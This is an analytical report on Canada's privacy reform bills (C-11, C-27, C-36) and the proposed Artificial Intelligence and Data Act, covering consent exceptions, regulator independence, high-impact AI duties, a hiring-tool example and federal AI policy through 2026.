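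The reply is convincing for the delivery, because a shopper who has asked for a parcel gains no control by ticking a box before the driver can call. It is weak for companies that have no direct relationship with the person. People can hardly expect a company they have never heard of to collect their data, and they are unlikely to complain about a use they don't know about.

It also doesn't answer the second half of Therrien's objection. A law can require fewer consent requests and still put privacy ahead of a company's interests when they conflict. Section 12 of Bill C-11 (2020) was a partial safeguard. It limited companies to appropriate purposes and listed factors for judging them, including whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits. But the company would judge this first, and in most cases nobody else would check its judgment.

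### What changed in 2022 and 2026

The government reintroduced the Consumer Privacy Protection Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, alongside AIDA. The new version dropped the exception for companies with no direct relationship with the person and added one for "legitimate interests", under which a company could collect or use data without consent if its interest outweighed any adverse effect on the individual. The company would have to assess those effects first and could not use the exception to influence people's behaviour.

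Other changes gave more protection to minors' information and excluded anonymized data from the act. Companies would have to explain only those automated decisions that could have a significant impact. Geist (2026) noted in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* that a committee of MPs later added language recognizing privacy as a fundamental right.

After that bill lapsed too, Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, tabled Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act.

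| | Bill C-11 (2020) | Bill C-27 (2022) | Bill C-36 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose clause | Right of privacy alongside companies' needs | Same at first; committee added "fundamental right" | Fundamental right, still alongside companies' needs |
| Use without consent | Listed business activities, some with no direct relationship | Shorter list, plus legitimate interests | Similar, with privacy impact assessments for legitimate interests |
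| Automated decisions | Explanation on request | Explanation if the impact could be significant | Explanation and human review if the effect is legal or similarly significant |
| Moving data | Only under frameworks set by cabinet | Same | Same |
| Orders | Privacy Commissioner | Privacy Commissioner | New commission |
| Penalties | Tribunal | Tribunal | New commission |
| Maximum penalty | C$10 million or 3% | Same | Same |
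| Maximum fine | C$25 million or 5% | Same | Same |
| Outcome | Lapsed August 2021 | Lapsed January 2025 | Not yet law |

Recognizing privacy as a fundamental right partly addresses Therrien's concern. But Geist thinks the change's importance may be overstated, because the purpose clause still balances the right against other interests. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) also describes the new act as balancing individuals' interests with organizations' needs. The change might help a regulator or judge decide a close case, but it would not give anyone a separate right to enforce.

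The exceptions to consent have grown, as CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out in *Bill C-36* (2026), though it also credits the bill with stronger language on rights. The legitimate-interest exception now appears to cover disclosing data as well as collecting and using it, judging by section 15(6), as quoted in *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026) by the privacy lawyer David Fraser. Fraser asks whether the ban on influencing people would cover search rankings, video recommendations or advertisements. If it covers advertisements, the retailer would still need consent to sell the shopper's number; otherwise, it might not.

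Fraser also found it odd that the consent rules would not let companies rely on implied consent for an activity needed to provide a product someone has requested, such as charging a card for a burger. Officials at a briefing could not tell Fraser whether this was deliberate. It may matter little in practice, since section 18 would already let the restaurant collect and use the card details for that purpose without consent.

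Anonymized data would again fall outside the act. Companies would have to alter the data permanently, so that there was no reasonably foreseeable risk of anyone identifying the person. In 2019, ISED doubted that such anonymization was achievable in practice. If it was right, the exemption should cover very little data, but the details depend on regulations the government has yet to write.

Under the 2026 bill, if a bank's software rejected someone's mortgage application, that person could get an explanation and seek a human review, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada’s Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*. Neither earlier bill offered human review. But the right to an explanation is narrower than in the 2020 bill, and probably would not let someone ask why a streaming service had recommended a film, as the 2020 bill would have. The 2026 bill would also expressly treat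 what a company infers about someone, such as a likely illness, as personal information.

The government also promotes the bill as a response to surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to charge customers different prices. Geist points out that the bill never mentions the practice. Instead, it relies on the general rule that companies may handle data only for appropriate purposes, and the new regulator would have to decide how that rule applies to pricing.

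Anyone harmed by a contravention could sue once the regulator or a court had established it. Fraser worries about the number of lawsuits and gives the Tim Hortons coffee chain as an example. Investigators found in 2022 that the company had broken privacy law by collecting location data through its app, which had about 1.6 million active users in July 2020. Fraser argues that under the bill each of those users might be able to sue in a local court, even though the company had not used the data. That probably overstates the risk, because users would have to show loss or injury, and many would have little to claim. The class actions over the app ended in a settlement worth about C$16 million, which the company paid in gift cards.

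### Replacing the Privacy Commissioner

The biggest change in 2026 is that the Privacy Commissioner would no longer enforce privacy law in the private sector, but would keep responsibility for federal departments. Companies would instead answer to the online-safety regulator proposed in Bill C-34 (2026), renamed the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Cabinet would appoint its five members and designate one as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner.

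This new commissioner would investigate companies and issue notices of contravention with proposed orders and penalties. A notice would take effect unless the company challenged it, in which case the wider commission would review it and the company could then appeal to the Federal Court. This removes the separate tribunal that critics had expected to cause delay.

The Government of Canada argues that a single body could deal more coherently with issues that involve both privacy and safety, such as age checks, AI-generated content and child protection online. It also says that a designated commissioner with specialist staff would keep responsibility for privacy clear.

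The main objection is the loss of independence. Both houses of Parliament approve the Privacy Commissioner, who reports directly to them, while cabinet would choose the new regulator. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator*, could find no peer democracy where one body oversees both private-sector privacy and online harms. Britain and Australia have separate regulators that coordinate on shared problems, and EU law requires independent data protection authorities. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* adds that the commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting foreign investment in AI.

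Geist also doubts that the commission could fairly review its own penalties. The commissioner who issued a notice could not take part in the review, but other members of the same privacy division could. On appeal, the Federal Court would generally defer to the commission on the facts and the size of the penalty.

The critics have the stronger argument. Much of the privacy regulator's work concerns banks, insurers and shops, not social media, although age checks do raise both privacy and safety questions. Nor is it necessary to replace the Privacy Commissioner to get binding orders, since the two earlier bills would have given that office the power to make them. The EU has recognized PIPEDA as adequate since 2001, which lets companies send personal data from Europe to Canada without extra safeguards such as special contracts. A less independent regulator could put that status at risk, and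 with it some trade, though the EU has not said that it would.

### When the new law could start

Geist (2026) explains in *New Rights, New Powers, Long Delays* that Bill C-36 (2026) can take effect only after Bill C-34 (2026) becomes law and cabinet then sets up the commission and adds privacy to its mandate. After that, cabinet could bring the new privacy act into force and repeal PIPEDA's privacy rules.

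Officials said that establishing the commission could take up to 18 months after royal assent, and that PIPEDA and the Privacy Commissioner would remain in place during the transition, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*. If both bills passed by mid-2027, the new law could start around the end of 2028. Geist expects 2030 or 2031 because he allows at least two more years for the commission to develop privacy expertise. Those two years are his own estimate, but it would make little sense to start the law before anyone could enforce it. The right to move data would take even longer because it again depends on further regulations.

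The bill's stage in December 2026 is unclear. In late August, the Parliament of Canada still listed it at second reading, with only first reading completed. According to Geist's *Privacy*, Parliament was debating privacy reform, among other subjects, in late October.

The two earlier bills had the short title *Digital Charter Implementation Act*. Bill C-36 (2026) has no short title, and its long title does not mention the Digital Charter. Nor do the government's backgrounder and the statement from the Department of Justice Canada. The backgrounder refers to consultations since 2018 and to "previous proposed legislation" but presents the bill as a key part of the government's national AI strategy, *AI for All*.

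## Artificial intelligence and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

None of the Digital Charter's ten principles mentions artificial intelligence. The 2019 action plan treated AI mainly as an industry for the government to support, and ISED's discussion paper on privacy treated it as a source of automated decisions that companies should explain. In 2022, the government proposed Canada's first general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of a bill named after the Digital Charter.

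Principle 7, on the ethical use of data, covers only part of the subject of such a law, though it looks like the obvious basis for one. Triage software built entirely from records that patients had agreed to share could still misclassify someone having a heart attack as safe to send home. Safety comes under principle 2, but that principle concerns the services Canadians use, and a job applicant rejected by an employer's software hasn't used a service. Principle 10 could support AIDA's penalties, but not the duties those penalties enforce.

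The government never said which principle it was relying on for AIDA. François-Philippe Champagne, who had succeeded Bains as innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27 (2022) on 16 June 2022. *New laws to strengthen Canadians’ privacy protection and trust* (Government of Canada, 2022) says that the bill would continue to implement the Digital Charter and create rules for responsible AI, and quotes Champagne on the need for "safety and trust". *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) lists only principles 3, 4 and 10 in its background on the Digital Charter, and these fit the privacy part of the bill better than AIDA.

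### What AIDA would have required

AIDA's regulatory part applied to anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It probably left out a tool that a company built for its own use within one province. AIDA also excluded federal government institutions and any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Cabinet could exempt other federal and provincial bodies by regulation.

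The Act defined an AI system broadly. According to the law firm AHBL, the definition covered technology that processed data about human activities using machine learning, a neural network "or another technique" to produce content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. It seems to have excluded software that forecast earthquakes from seismic readings alone, since those readings are not data about human activities.

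AIDA was meant to prevent harm and biased output. "Harm" covered only physical or psychological injury, property damage and financial loss suffered by individuals. "Biased output" meant a result that put someone at a disadvantage, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. It did not include output intended to reduce a disadvantage that a group already faced.

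Most of the duties applied only to high-impact systems, and the bill left the criteria for these to regulations. Anyone responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it met the criteria. If it did, they had to:

- take measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output;
- check that people followed those measures and that they worked;
- keep records of the measures and of the reasons for the assessment;
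- tell the minister as soon as feasible if the system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm".

Anyone who supplied or ran a high-impact system also had to publish a plain-language description of it. A separate duty on handling anonymized data applied whether or not the system was high-impact.

The minister could demand records, order a company to pay for an audit and require it to fix any problems the audit found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it. The minister could also appoint a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate any of these powers to that person.

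Breaking the regulatory duties was an offence, with a maximum fine of C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher. The privacy part of the bill set the same limit for administrative monetary penalties, but a company had to be convicted in court before it could be fined under AIDA. AIDA also allowed administrative monetary penalties, but left the amounts and procedure to regulations.

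AIDA also created three criminal offences that applied to all AI systems. The first was possessing or using personal information to build or run a system, knowing or believing that the information was illegally obtained. The second was supplying a system that caused serious harm to a person or substantial damage to property, knowing that such harm or damage was likely or being reckless about it. The third was supplying a system with intent to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss occurred. Companies faced fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, and individuals could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

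### The companion document and the 2023 amendments

On 13 March 2023, nine months after tabling the bill, ISED published a guide to how it expected AIDA to work (Thompson, 2023, *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*). The guide, the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, calls AIDA "an important milestone in implementing the Digital Charter", again without naming any of the Charter's principles.

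The guide listed four kinds of system that interested the government: tools that screen people for jobs or services, biometric systems, content recommendation and other systems that influence behaviour on a large scale, and systems critical to health and safety. It also explained when a difference in results might be justified. A lender's system could consider income, which often correlates with race and gender, because income is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. The system could not use stand-ins for race or gender as signs of creditworthiness, or make the underlying correlation worse.

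ISED expected to need six months to consult on regulations, twelve to draft them, three to consult on the drafts and three to bring them into force. AIDA would therefore have started at least two years after royal assent, and the first years would have focused on education and voluntary compliance.

Champagne described possible amendments to the House of Commons industry committee in early October 2023 and sent the full text on 28 November, as Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) also records. In the letter and guide that came with the text, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) explained that the most consistent request had been for more clarity. A new schedule would make a system high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into any of seven classes:

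1. decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. biometric identification without consent, or the use of biometrics to assess behaviour or state of mind;
4. moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search engines and social media;
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices that were already regulated;
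6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about people in cases before them;
7. helping police and other peace officers carry out their duties.

Self-driving vehicles, which the companion document had given as an example of a safety-critical system, fit none of the classes. The government may have thought existing vehicle safety law was enough, since it said it had designed the list to avoid duplicating other laws. Cabinet could add, change or remove classes by regulation, after considering the effects on individuals, human rights, the economy and society.

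The amendments also covered general-purpose systems, which are designed for many uses, including uses their developers had not foreseen. One example is a chatbot that can write, translate and answer questions. Before releasing such a system, a company would have to assess the foreseeable risks, reduce them, test whether its measures worked and include features for human oversight. It would also have to make "best efforts" to ensure people could recognize the system's output as AI-generated, using free software if necessary. An outside assessor would then check that the company had complied. The amendments did not require an outside assessment before a company released a high-impact system, although the Commissioner could order an audit if there were grounds to suspect a breach.

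Another new rule covered every AI system within AIDA's scope. If people might mistake a system for a human being, the company running it would have to tell them it was AI. The marked-up text in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows that this rule replaced the duty on anonymized data.

### A hiring tool under the three sets of rules

Suppose a Toronto software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a grocery chain with stores across Canada uses it. The tool marks people down for gaps in their work history, so women who took time off to raise children tend to rank low.

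Under AIDA as tabled, the bill alone would not have shown the two companies whether the tool was a high-impact system. The regulations would probably have classed it as one, because job screening was on the government's list of interests. Both companies would then have needed measures to find and reduce bias. The software company might have compared the scores of men and women with similar qualifications, and the chain might have checked who was reaching its shortlists. The ranking could count as biased output even though the tool did not use an applicant's sex, because the definition included indirect discrimination.

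The amendments would have made clear that the tool was covered, since hiring was in the first class. They also divided the duties between the software company and the chain. Before the first sale, the software company would have to assess the tool's likely effects, test its safeguards against bias and write an operating manual. The chain would have to run its own tests, have people oversee the tool and record in writing which staff were responsible for what. It would also have to suspend the tool if it caused "serious harm" or if the safeguards against such harm did not work. ISED gave death and bodily harm as examples of serious harm, so a chain that discovered bias could probably keep using the tool while it carried out its duty to reduce the bias.

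Neither version gave a rejected applicant much recourse. The law firm BLG (2022) noted that AIDA created no new individual rights. The applicant could read the chain's published description of the tool but could not use AIDA to demand an explanation of her own ranking.

The privacy part of the bill provided for explanations of automated decisions, but it probably would not have covered her. Charland and colleagues explain that it applied to job applicants' information only at federally regulated businesses, such as banks and telecommunications companies. A bank using the same tool would have had to publish a general account of it and explain a ranking on request. An applicant to the grocery chain would have had to rely on human rights law, and the Government of Canada acknowledged that people affected by AI bias might never know it had happened.

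### Objections and the government's replies

Civil liberties groups raised concerns about fundamental rights under AIDA, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, suggested in a report that the government "consider withdrawing" the whole bill. Both appear in the reading list on the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

The technology lawyer Barry Sookman wrote in *AIDA Companion Document* that members of Parliament and the public worried that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill". Regulations were to set the criteria for high-impact systems and define "material harm", and could specify what counted as a justification for biased output. The bill did not define "serious harm", although two of its offences depended on the seriousness of the damage.

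The government replied that regulations would be more precise, easier to update and easier to align with the European Union's AI Act. That argument is reasonable for technical standards but weaker for not specifying in the law which types of system it would cover, and the government largely conceded this when it proposed the seven classes. Even after the amendments, a company would have had to carry out most of its duties "in accordance with the regulations", so it would have known that the law applied to it but not exactly what it had to do.

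Critics also objected that the government had held no public consultation on AIDA before tabling it. The privacy reforms had at least begun with a discussion paper. The government didn't really answer the objection in its official documents. In the companion document it promised broad consultation, but only after royal assent, and in his letter Champagne thanked people for feedback received since the bill was tabled. Consulting on regulations could have improved the details but could not have changed the definition of harm or the choice of regulator.

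The choice of regulator was controversial because ISED promotes the AI industry. ISED reported that some stakeholders, whom it did not name, saw a conflict of interest between enforcing the law and pursuing economic development. In its companion document, ISED argued that enforcement and policy had to be closely coordinated in the early years, and pointed out that independent prosecutors, not the minister, would decide whether to bring charges.

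The amendments partly met this objection. They gave the Commissioner, not the minister, the power to investigate and audit companies, and required an annual public report. The minister could request an audit, but the Commissioner had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds. However, the Commissioner would still be far less independent than the Privacy Commissioner. The minister would choose an ISED official for the post and would still decide whether to order a company to fix or withdraw a system. If the post was vacant, the minister would also exercise the Commissioner's powers.

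Critics objected that the definition of harm covered only individuals. Widespread fake videos might weaken trust in an election without injuring any particular person or costing them money. The government answered that harm to many individuals would count as more severe, and that the rules on biased output dealt with large-scale discrimination. Neither answer covers the election example, because even biased output had to affect an individual on a prohibited ground. The amendments did not change the definition, but they dealt with part of the problem through the duty to make AI-generated content recognizable. They also let cabinet consider harm to society when revising the list of high-impact uses.

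Businesses and researchers worried, by contrast, that the law would require too much. The Government of Canada acknowledged fears that regulation would be inflexible or would stigmatize the field. It said that AIDA would not regulate research in itself, that publishing an open-source model alone would not trigger the duties on supplying a system, and that smaller firms would not need the same procedures as large ones. Developers still feared being held responsible for what customers did with their products, so the amendments gave developers, suppliers and operators separate duties. This made the law clearer but much longer, and the amendments also added detailed requirements specific to general-purpose systems.

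The government also rejected calls to cover its own use of AI. ISED argued that federal departments already had to respect the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and follow an internal directive on automated decisions. AIDA would still have applied to companies selling high-impact systems to police forces or courts. Someone wrongly flagged by police software might have benefited from the seller's testing, but AIDA would have placed no duty on a federal police force that used the software carelessly.

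### Second reading, committee and prorogation

The House of Commons began debating the bill at second reading on 4 November 2022. One member, in a speech recorded by openparliament.ca, described it as "just a year or so behind". The House approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023, by 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. It probably held two votes so that members could vote on AIDA separately from the privacy measures.

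The industry committee started its hearings that September. It had agreed to wait for the text of the AIDA amendments until it reached that part of the bill. It had held ten meetings when Champagne sent them. He urged the committee to act quickly, warning that delay would leave AI systems "unregulated in Canada for many more years".

According to the Parliament of Canada, the committee held 34 meetings on the bill, the last on 26 September 2024. It was still reviewing the bill clause by clause when prorogation ended the session on 6 January 2025, according to Mondaq's *Federal privacy reform*. The bill never returned to the full House or reached the Senate, so the amendments to AIDA remained proposals.

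Even if AIDA had become law just before the session ended, it would not have taken effect before January 2027 under ISED's timetable. But the regulations would have been nearly finished by late 2026, and companies could have been preparing for them. Because AIDA was in the same bill as the privacy reforms, those reforms lapsed too, although they had been in progress since 2019.

### Federal AI policy since 2025

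In May 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. His appointment did not create a fully separate department. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada still issues announcements for him, including *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

Carney launched that strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. According to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy*, it aims to add nearly C$200 billion to the economy, create 250,000 AI-related jobs in five years and raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. It also promises basic AI training for all Canadians and help for smaller businesses. Aldane (2026), in *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, describes it as a ten-year plan that emphasizes public trust and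 Canadian control over technology. In a July interview with Nichols (2026), published in *Q&A*, Solomon called AI a foundational technology and argued that Canada needed its own digital alternatives.

The strategy is less specific about risks. It promises to protect workers and children, but *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) found it light on timelines and details. *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) made the same point about safety. Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). In 2022, the government presented regulation as the way to build trust in AI, while the headline targets of the 2026 strategy are about jobs, growth and adoption.

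Some of AIDA's subject matter has moved into other bills. Bill C-36 (2026) covers explanations and human review of automated decisions, and Bill C-34 (2026) covers chatbots and the labelling of some AI-generated content. Neither appears to replace AIDA's central requirement that companies look for harm and bias in many kinds of high-impact systems, including the grocery chain's hiring tool.

Solomon has talked more about safety since the summer. At a Montreal conference in September, he promised a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). Days later, The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) that he had discussed such an organization with his foreign counterparts. In November, he shared concerns about the most advanced AI and said that "our number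 one priority is Canadian safety" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). None of these statements commits the government to a new general AI law. The government does not appear to have announced one, but it has not clearly ruled one out.
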